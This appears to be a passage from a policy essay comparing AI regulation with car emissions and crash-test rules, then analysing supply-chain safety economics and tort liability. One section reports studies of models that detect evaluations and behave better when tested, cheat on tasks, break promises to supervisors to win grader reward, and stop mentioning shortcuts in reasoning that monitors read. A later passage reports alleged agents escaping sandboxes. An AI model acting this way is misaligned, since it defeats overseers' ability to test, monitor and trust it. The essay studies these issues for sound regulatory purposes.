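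The 1970 Act did more to get the catalytic converter mass-produced than to get it invented. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary converter by the late 1950s. Carmakers then took part in what the government called a years-long conspiracy to keep such technology off the market, and they began seriously improving the converter only after the Act. Commercial motives explain little of the change, because a buyer who pays for a cleaner exhaust shares the benefit with everyone else in the city. John German, a former EPA official, told the motoring magazine Hagerty that car companies are also afraid to put new things into production quickly in case they go wrong.

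A converter is somewhat like a filter on a chatbot, since it cleans what comes out of the engine without changing how the engine burns fuel. Honda met the 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning how its engines burned fuel. The EPA had no reason to prefer Honda's method, because a converter cleans the exhaust wherever the car is driven. But later limits on nitrogen oxides required a new kind of converter that works only if a computer keeps the mix of fuel and air within a narrow range. By tightening the limits, the government eventually led carmakers to change the engine as well as the exhaust system.

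An AI regulator might get the same result by raising its standard until filters alone could not meet it. The regulator would need a measure as clear as grams per mile. Such measures exist for some behaviours, such as refusing to state a dose, but not for honesty.

### Strong on the side that the test hits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. It can't keep a car off the market, but carmakers want good ratings for their advertising. Its experience is therefore evidence about how companies respond to tests, whether or not the law requires them to pass.

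In 2012 IIHS introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The test imitates a car clipping a tree or a pole, a crash that bypasses most of the structure designed to absorb the impact. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

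The institute's engineers tested whether the passenger was as safe as the driver by crashing seven small SUVs on the passenger side. All seven had good ratings on the driver's side.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Looked the same on both sides? | Passenger-side structure compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson 2016 | Good | Yes | Similar |
| Buick Encore 2015 | Acceptable | Yes | Almost identical |
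| Honda CR-V 2015 | Acceptable | Yes | Similar |
| Mazda CX-5 2015 | Acceptable | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester 2014 | Marginal | Yes | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue 2014 | Marginal | No | 10 inches more intrusion |
| Toyota RAV4 2015 | Poor | No | 13 inches more intrusion |

"Intrusion" means how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off, and the RAV4's door came open. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers removed. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side, a difference an inspector could not have seen.

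Seven models are a small sample, and three of them did about equally well on both sides. But comparing two tests of the RAV4 makes the explanation more convincing. In an older IIHS test, 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier, and the RAV4 did well when IIHS engineers ran that test on the passenger side. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

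Manufacturers weren't cheating when they improved the driver's side first. IIHS had encouraged them to start there if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and every car on the road has a driver. The changes did protect drivers, but passengers had to wait for similar protection until their side was tested too.

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first group was rated poor or marginal for structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). By April 2018, when the institute's top award required at least an acceptable passenger-side rating, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, as FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported. These weren't all the same models as in 2016, so the figures don't show exactly how much manufacturers improved. Some manufacturers were slower,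 and in a group of eight midsize SUVs, the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee rated only marginal, according to autoevolution's *Major Flaws Revealed by the IIHS Passenger-Side Small Overlap Front Crash Test*.

Even a fixed test can save many lives. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* cites a study of ten years of crashes, which found that drivers of cars rated good for side protection were 70 per cent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. But people still died in faster collisions, and the vehicles that hit them had grown heavier. IIHS therefore raised the weight of the test barrier from 3,300 to about 4,200 pounds and increased its speed.

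The same narrowness could easily appear in a chatbot. If a regulator tests the rule on dosage advice in English, and the developer trains on English examples, a fifteen-year-old who asks in Farsi might still get the dose. DeepSeek R1's censorship weakened in this way in Korean and Farsi.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

For a US emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, and nobody steers. Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on if these matched a test and reduced them in normal driving.

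Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and they passed the official tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, or up to nine times for those with larger, 3.0-litre engines, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group where John German then worked, had hired them to measure diesel cars on American roads. They put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through cities, along motorways and up hills. The two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

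The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator, CARB, retested them and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted what the software did only after CARB and the EPA refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The two regulators announced the violation on 18 September 2015, in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

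A week later, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that it was adding tests to find such "defeat devices", as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. The EPA didn't tell them what the tests would be. The European Union was already preparing a road test with portable instruments, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first, the EU allowed cars to emit nitrogen oxides on the road at 2.1 times the level allowed in the laboratory.

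In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion for civil and customs claims. That comes to about $7,300 a car, before the cost of repairs and of buying cars back. Suppose honest emission controls would have cost an extra $500 a car. Given those penalties, cheating would have paid only if the company put the chance of discovery below about 7 per cent. The company may well have thought the chance was that low, since regulators relied on a laboratory test whose details were public.

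### When nobody intends the cheating

AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, although no engineer programmed them to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier could use that activity to identify the test more than 70 per cent of the time for every model.

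The newest models often mention that they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). How much this matters depends on whether the model acts on the suspicion and how often it has the same suspicion during real work. Volkswagen's software worked because it could tell a test from ordinary driving, but a model that always suspects a test may behave the same way everywhere.

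Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers gave Mythos 5.2 a high score for evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this seemed to shape a real choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

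*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures such a change directly. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat, and it cheated 34 per cent of the time. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line cut the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

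Larger studies suggest the same effect but don't establish its size. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Schoen and colleagues, in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test, and could take more when the researchers removed that reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that models might also behave worse in tests, because nothing they do in a simulation has consequences, so a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

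Experts with privileged access can disagree about what a good result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in recent tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had become better at noticing tests. A regulator trying to find out whether its rule had improved training would face the same question, probably with less access.

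Training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3. They trained one copy on each of two sets of invented documents. The first set implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even at the expense of honesty, and the second implied that it rewarded honesty, even at the expense of finishing the task. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

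A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learnt that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. These versions had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that people used. But they suggest that ordinary training for ability can make good behaviour depend more on what the model predicts will earn a high score. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more kinds of test may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will pass them all.

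Google came across a related problem. Like other recent models, Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers read that text for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

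In a comparable run without that penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is very probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and was not used to train any released model, but a regulator could easily recreate the problem on a larger scale. If a law punished a developer whenever an inspector found a confession of cheating in a model's reasoning, the easiest response would be to train the model to stop confessing.

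Volkswagen's employees meant to deceive the regulator, and they did it with code that investigators could eventually find. Nobody at Google wanted a model whose cheating was harder to detect. A developer may therefore submit a model for testing in good faith and be as misled by the result as the regulator is. Laws against fraud will do little to prevent this, because there may be no dishonest employee to prosecute and no identifiable mechanism for cheating in the model's weights.

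### Tests that make real improvement the cheaper choice

A developer that cares only about cost will really improve its model if

cost of real improvement < cost of passing the test alone + (chance of discovery × penalty).

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that real improvement costs $60 million in post-training and passing a known set of questions costs $5 million. These numbers and the others below are invented.

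| Test design (costs in $ million) | Passing the test alone | Chance of discovery | Penalty | Expected cost of narrow compliance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions, no checks in use | 5 | 0% | 150 | 5 | Narrow |
| Varied, undisclosed questions | 35 | 0% | 150 | 35 | Narrow |
| Known questions, checks in use | 5 | 30% | 150 | 50 | Narrow |
| Varied questions and checks in use | 35 | 30% | 150 | 80 | Real |
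| Known questions, checks in use, larger penalty | 5 | 30% | 400 | 125 | Real |

A test with varied questions takes more work to pass because the developer has to prepare for more of what the rule covers. If a test samples every language, every way of disguising a request and conversations of every length, a developer can hardly pass it without doing most of the work the rule was meant to bring about. The regulator can publish the standard but keep the questions secret, as the EPA did with its extra tests. Under China's standard, by contrast, companies run tests from their own question banks.

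Tests are harder to keep secret with chatbots than with cars. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the inspector types, and could train the model on those questions before the next inspection. The regulator would have to keep writing new questions or run the model on its own computers. It would also have to make the tests look like ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. It also studied whether the models could tell such scenarios from real deployment, which gives some idea of how far to trust the sabotage results.

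Checking a model while people are using it is the equivalent of driving the Jetta up a hill. A regulator might compare a chatbot's test answers with a sample of its answers to real users, with names removed. Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, supports such checks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company reviewed the model for 24 hours before wide internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using it under monitoring.

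Such checks also have limits. The West Virginia researchers only had to measure a gas, but anyone checking an AI agent has to work out what it was trying to do. AISI found that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Finding rare failures also requires reading through many conversations. If a model recommends a dangerous dose for a child once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case.

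A penalty for discrepancies would apply when a model behaves materially worse in use than it did in the test. It needs a minimum standard alongside it, or a developer could avoid the penalty with a model that behaved equally badly in both. It also has to apply whether or not anyone meant to cheat, because otherwise a developer gains nothing by looking for discrepancies it didn't intend. If a developer faced a 30 per cent chance of a $150 million penalty, its expected loss would be $45 million. If it could halve that chance by spending $10 million on its own tests, it would save $12.5 million overall.

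The developer also needs a reason to be open about what it finds. If it faces the same penalty for a gap it reports as for one a regulator discovers, it may prefer not to look, or may train the model until the warning signs disappear. A much smaller penalty for gaps that developers report and correct would make it in their interest to look.

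## Should the rule fall on the model maker or the application builder?

The earlier examples of testing costs assumed that the company that trains the model also answers to the regulator. If a law instead sets a minimum standard for application builders, such as a pharmacy that adapts someone else's model for its website, the regulator may never contact the model maker.

### How the two companies divide the work and the money

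*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants on OpenAI's models. For one assistant, CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months preparing about 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning. A builder typically uploads its data to the maker's servers, pays for fine-tuning based on the amount of data, and then pays based on how much customers use the finished model. The maker therefore earns more when the builder's product sells well.

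Application builders far outnumber model makers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could inspect the makers far more easily, but a maker can't foresee every use of its model.

According to the economics of accident law, if several parties can each reduce a harm and a rule leaves one of them with nothing to lose, that party will tend to do too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI. A rule on application builders might still affect model makers through the fees that builders are willing to pay, but two recent economic models give conflicting results on whether it would.

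### A weak rule on builders can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between one maker and one builder. In its simplest form, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the companies move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety (a floor) for the maker, the builder or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
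3. The maker raises safety by some amount, x.
4. The builder adds a further amount, y, or abandons the product, in which case neither company earns anything.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × (x + y). If the maker's share is δ, the profits are:

maker's profit = δ × r × (x + y) − c₀ × x²

builder's profit = (1 − δ) × r × (x + y) − c₁ × y²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

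Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The builder earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, where adding more would cost more than it earns. It adds this amount regardless of what the maker did, so if the maker does less, the builder won't make up the difference and the maker loses revenue. The maker therefore also contributes 0.25, and final safety is 0.50.

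Now suppose the regulator requires the builder's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which it already exceeds. The maker now knows that if it contributes nothing, the builder must add the whole 0.40 or leave the market. The builder would stay, because it would still make a small profit. The maker would then collect half the revenue from a product with a safety level of 0.40, which is 0.20, and have no costs. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops working on safety.

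| Rule | Maker adds | Builder adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Builder must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Builder must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Builder must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Maker must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
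| Maker must reach 0.50 and builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any floor on the builder between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. The maker doesn't gain from exploiting a lower floor. A higher floor raises safety, but the maker then leaves the builder with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful floor exists for any fixed split that gives both companies a share. The harmful range is wider when the maker's share is larger.

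The companies can also renegotiate the split once they know the rule. With a floor of 0.49, the split that maximises their combined profit gives the maker about 88 per cent of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49. By the same calculation, renegotiation would prevent the fall with a floor of 0.40, because the companies would earn more in total if the maker took slightly under 40 per cent, a share at which it would prefer to keep contributing. The danger is therefore greatest when the floor is only slightly below the level of safety the companies already achieve.

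### Rules that make a promise believable

The last row of the table shows the best outcome for safety, and both companies earn more there than they do without a rule. Promises from each company to contribute 0.50 wouldn't secure this outcome, because once the maker has contributed, the builder can add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.250, while the maker's profit drops to 0.125. The maker can anticipate this, so it doesn't contribute 0.50.

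Floors on both companies solve the problem because the builder can no longer break its promise. Economists call such a constraint a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. A contract could also bind the builder if the companies could measure safety and enforce the terms, but the game doesn't allow contracts.

In a fuller version of the game, both companies also invest in performance. If safety work makes performance cheaper to improve, minimum safety requirements for both companies can raise both safety and performance, and the companies may exceed the required level of safety. If it makes performance more expensive to improve, the same requirements reduce investment in performance. When the rule covers only the builder, the maker in these simulations works on performance alone and leaves safety to the builder,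 so such a rule would change the maker's training in the wrong direction.

### A market in which builders make up the difference

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one maker serving several competing builders and found no backfiring. The maker first decides how much safety training to do. Each builder then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add and competes for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified advice, cost the builder money through fines or a damaged reputation. The builder's cost for each unit it sells is

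c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

- c is the builder's cost per unit, including accidents but not the maker's fee.
- a is what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the extra cost when nobody does any additional safety training.
- n is the number of safety examples that the maker collects and trains on.
- k is the number that the builder adds.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the maker's general examples carry over to the builder's particular task.
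- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

The 1 added to n stands for the safety that the model has before any extra training.

Suppose forty online pharmacies use the same model, and each order costs a pharmacy $10 to handle plus up to 60 cents for accidents, so a is 10 and b is 0.60. Let ρ and β both be one half, which means taking square roots. If the maker trains on 99 examples, it contributes the square root of 100, or 10. If a pharmacy adds 15 examples of its own, the total is 10 + 15 = 25. The square root of 25 is 5, so accidents cost the pharmacy 60 ÷ 5 = 12 cents an order.

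| Case | Maker's examples (n) | Each pharmacy's examples (k) | Total | Cost per order (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 0 | 1 | $10.60 |
| Starting point | 99 | 15 | 25 | $10.12 |
| Pharmacies do more | 99 | 26 | 36 | $10.10 |
| Maker does more, pharmacies carry on as before | 440 | 15 | 36 | $10.10 |
| Maker does more, pharmacies cut back | 440 | 4 | 25 | $10.12 |

An example from a pharmacy helps that pharmacy far more than one from the model maker does, but the maker's examples help all forty pharmacies at once. Reaching a total of 36 takes either 341 more examples from the maker or 11 more from each pharmacy, or 440 in all.

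The last row shows what would actually happen. In Tsoy's model, a builder adds training examples until one more would cost more than it saves, so it aims for a fixed total. If that total is 25 and the maker contributes more, the pharmacies free-ride by contributing less.

The maker also does less training than would be best for the industry. Suppose an example costs $1 whoever collects it, each pharmacy pays a flat subscription, and the maker and the pharmacies bargain as equals. If the maker collected 399 examples instead of 99, each pharmacy could collect 10 fewer. The maker would spend $300 more, and the pharmacies would save $400 in total. But the maker would get back only $200, half of that saving, through higher fees, so it doesn't do the extra training. The pharmacies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

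In this model, makers invest even less when they charge by use. Such fees, like those Qian and colleagues describe, raise the builder's cost of serving each customer.

### What a floor does at each end

In the pharmacy example, a rule requiring each pharmacy's chatbot to reach a total of 20 changes nothing, because they are all already at 25. A rule requiring 36 makes the chatbots safer, but the pharmacies do all the extra work and the maker still trains on 99 examples. Tsoy's formulas imply that a rule on builders leads the maker to do more safety training only in markets where the maker was already doing all of it. That is most likely when a very large number of builders share one model.

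A minimum requirement for the maker directly changes how it trains, but it may not make the final product safer. If the regulator requires 399 examples, the pharmacies cut back from 15 to 5 and the total stays at 25. The industry saves $100, but customers are no safer. The chatbots improve only if the requirement exceeds 624 examples, because the maker then contributes more than 25 by itself. A regulator who measured only the maker's training would think the 399-example requirement had worked.

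A very strict rule can drive the maker out of the market. Suppose each pharmacy would gain $180 from using the model under the rule, before paying for access. The maker could charge each pharmacy $90, or $3,600 in total. If the rule required 4,000 examples at $1 each, the maker would lose money and leave. A strict rule on the pharmacies could also drive the maker out, since they might stop using the model and the maker would have no customers.

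### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the squared costs in the earlier game and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Judging by the formulas, the more specific cause seems to be how a builder responds when the maker does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated builder adds a fixed amount, so the maker can't reduce its own effort without making the product worse. A floor lets the maker cut back because the builder must make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, builders make up the difference even without a rule, so a weak floor gives the maker no new opportunity to cut back.

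The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split before the maker trains, so a maker that does less still keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, they agree on fees afterwards, when a builder can offer less for a model that needs more work. A maker with more bargaining power is therefore more likely to exploit a weak rule in Laufer's model, but in Tsoy's it invests more because it keeps more of the benefit.

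Makers probably have considerable bargaining power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that they can lock builders in by bundling models with other tools. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of dealings between AI organisations. Among 1,204 companies with dealings that involved models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85 per cent of the links. This figure measures connections, not sales, so it is only a rough guide to who can dictate terms.

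The other difference is competition between builders. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads builders to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. But it also leaves them with less profit to protect, so fiercer competition can reduce their total investment in safety. Qian and colleagues similarly find that price competition can give builders less reason to spend on quality.

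A regulator who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth can still avoid the worst mistake. In both models, a floor on builders raises final safety if it exceeds the level they already achieve and nobody leaves the market. A floor below that level never helps, and in one model it may do harm. Requiring the maker to maintain its existing effort would prevent that harm, and in the first table a floor of 0.25 on the maker would be enough.

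### What both models leave out

In both models, a builder can only add safety, but real builders can also remove it, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A rule on makers alone could therefore fail even if every maker complied. Williams and colleagues would start with makers and require them to guard against risky modifications. They would add duties for particular builders only if those builders could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

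The models also assume that a builder's work can replace the maker's. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) compare a finished AI product to a blended soup, whose ingredients are hard to separate. They warn that a builder may be unable to reverse the maker's earlier choices. For example, a pharmacy can collect examples about ibuprofen, but it probably can't train away a deceptive tendency it has no way to detect.

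Tsoy covers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. This is a serious limit because builders in the model care about accidents only as far as accidents cost them money, and if a chatbot helped somebody make a biological weapon, the harm could be far more than the builder could pay. Both models also assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly, and experience with cars gives good reason to doubt this.

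### Data that would decide between them

Nobody has fitted either model to what developers actually do, and the necessary figures are mostly private. Cen and colleagues gathered over 13,000 public documents, but these leave out confidential deals. Researchers would need three kinds of record:

- Contracts would show whether companies fix prices before or after the maker trains, and whether builders can demand a particular level of safety.
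- Fees would show whether builders pay more for a safer model, and whether they pay less when a new rule gives them more work.
- Safety spending by makers and builders, alongside test results for the finished products, would show who cuts back when the other does more.

Researchers can test whether Laufer and colleagues or Tsoy is right without a new law, by observing how much safety work builders add when a maker releases a safer version of its model. We would expect builders to add the same amount as before if Laufer and colleagues are right, and less if Tsoy is right.

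A weak rule on builders would allow another test. Laufer and colleagues would expect makers to spend less on safety and product safety to fall to the legal minimum, while Tsoy would expect no change in either. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems might allow this test in December 2027, although the AI Act also puts duties on makers, which could hide a cut in their safety spending. Researchers would have to start recording that spending before then to tell whether the rule had changed it.

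## Does the threat of lawsuits change how models are trained?

Regulators set minimum standards for model makers and application builders before anyone is hurt, while courts usually act after an injured person or a bereaved family sues. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them in the cheapest way, which may be to change how it trains its models. Since 2024, families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of young people who had confided in chatbots, and both companies have changed their products.

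### What a developer would pay to prevent

Under the law of negligence, an injured person must show that a company took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. A design defect is a danger in a product's plan rather than a mistake in making one copy. In many American states, people who allege a design defect must describe a safer design the company could have used, which makes the claim resemble negligence.

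Suppose a chatbot causes ten serious injuries a year, and each would cost the developer $5 million in damages. The developer can add a filter, then improve post-training, and then have people review worrying conversations.

| Safety work ($ million a year) | Cost of the work | Injuries a year | Total cost if it pays for every injury | Total cost if it pays for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 50 | 12.5 |
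| Filter | 2 | 8 | 42 | 12 |
| Filter and post-training | 12 | 4 | 32 | 17 |
| Filter, post-training and human review | 37 | 2 | 47 | 39.5 |

If the developer pays for every injury, it adds the post-training, which costs $10 million and saves $20 million in damages, but not human review, which costs $25 million and saves only $10 million. If only a quarter of the injuries lead to payment, the post-training saves $5 million, less than it costs, so the developer stops at the filter.

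Negligence and strict liability should in theory lead to the same precautions, but only if courts can judge every precaution. A judge can easily see that a chatbot had no age check. To show that a developer rewarded the wrong answers in training, a plaintiff would need internal records and an expert who could explain how different rewards would have changed the chatbot's behavior. Negligence may therefore encourage precautions that are easy to demonstrate in court. Under strict liability, a developer saves money whenever it prevents an injury, even if no judge would have thought of the method.

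### Why the bill may never arrive

A company can't lose more than it has, so a developer worth $1 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm has little financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Character.AI, once worth over $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to weak revenue, so lawsuits weren't the only problem. In a bankruptcy, people with claims against the company usually have to share what is left with other creditors.

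Families also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, so even a family with a full record of bad answers must persuade a court that better answers would have made a difference. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, are suing OpenAI. In its defence, the company says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. This defence gives developers a reason to train their models to mention crisis lines often, whether or not that is the most helpful response.

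Disclaimers are another easy way for a company to protect itself. Its terms of use can tell people not to rely on its chatbot, and a prominent warning may defeat a claim that it failed to warn them. But terms are unlikely to bind people who never accepted them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state case about whether ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother, Suzanne Adams. OpenAI could hardly rely on terms that only her son had accepted.

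Insurance weakens the incentive that lawsuits create to train safer models, unless safer companies pay lower premiums. An insurer can check whether a warehouse has sprinklers, but it would struggle to tell whether a month of post-training had made a chatbot less likely to encourage a delusion.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to address harms too large for a developer to pay for. Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI. If a system caused a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on that possible catastrophe. The victim wouldn't have to show that anyone had acted maliciously or recklessly. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

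Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion would expect to lose only $5 million. The other $95 million wouldn't affect its decisions. If there is also a 1 in 20 chance of a near miss, the court can make up the difference with punitive damages of

$95 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.9 billion.

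The developer can afford that, so it now has a reason to prevent the whole expected harm.

American courts probably couldn't award such a sum under current law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the limit would be roughly $90 million, about a twentieth of the calculated sum. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the damages almost tenfold. Developers might respond to the threat of such damages by looking less hard for near misses, and a model that successfully deceived its overseers might not produce any.

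Lawsuits over near misses of a kind have already begun. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four non-profits, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform. The non-profits are asking a California court for an injunction (a binding order) against five AI developers. A judge could issue one without estimating what a catastrophe would cost, but would still have to decide what the developers must do differently.

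### Safer products or fewer of them?

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), using American data from the early 1980s. At low and moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. At very high levels, the effect became negative. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims about bad design. But the study measured spending and new products, not whether the research made products safer.

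In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in legal risk. Vitek made jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon, and many broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, although the Teflon in each implant had cost only a few cents. DuPont and other large suppliers soon stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

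Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with those on other medical technologies before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patenting of implant materials by their suppliers didn't change significantly. The suppliers had mostly withdrawn from a small market instead of developing safer materials for it. In 1998, Congress gave them broad protection from lawsuits over implants.

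A model maker that sells to companion apps resembles DuPont. If those apps brought in 1 per cent of its revenue and most of its legal risk, it could stop selling to them. OpenAI would find it much less attractive to withdraw ChatGPT over the conversations that lead to lawsuits, because ChatGPT is its main product.

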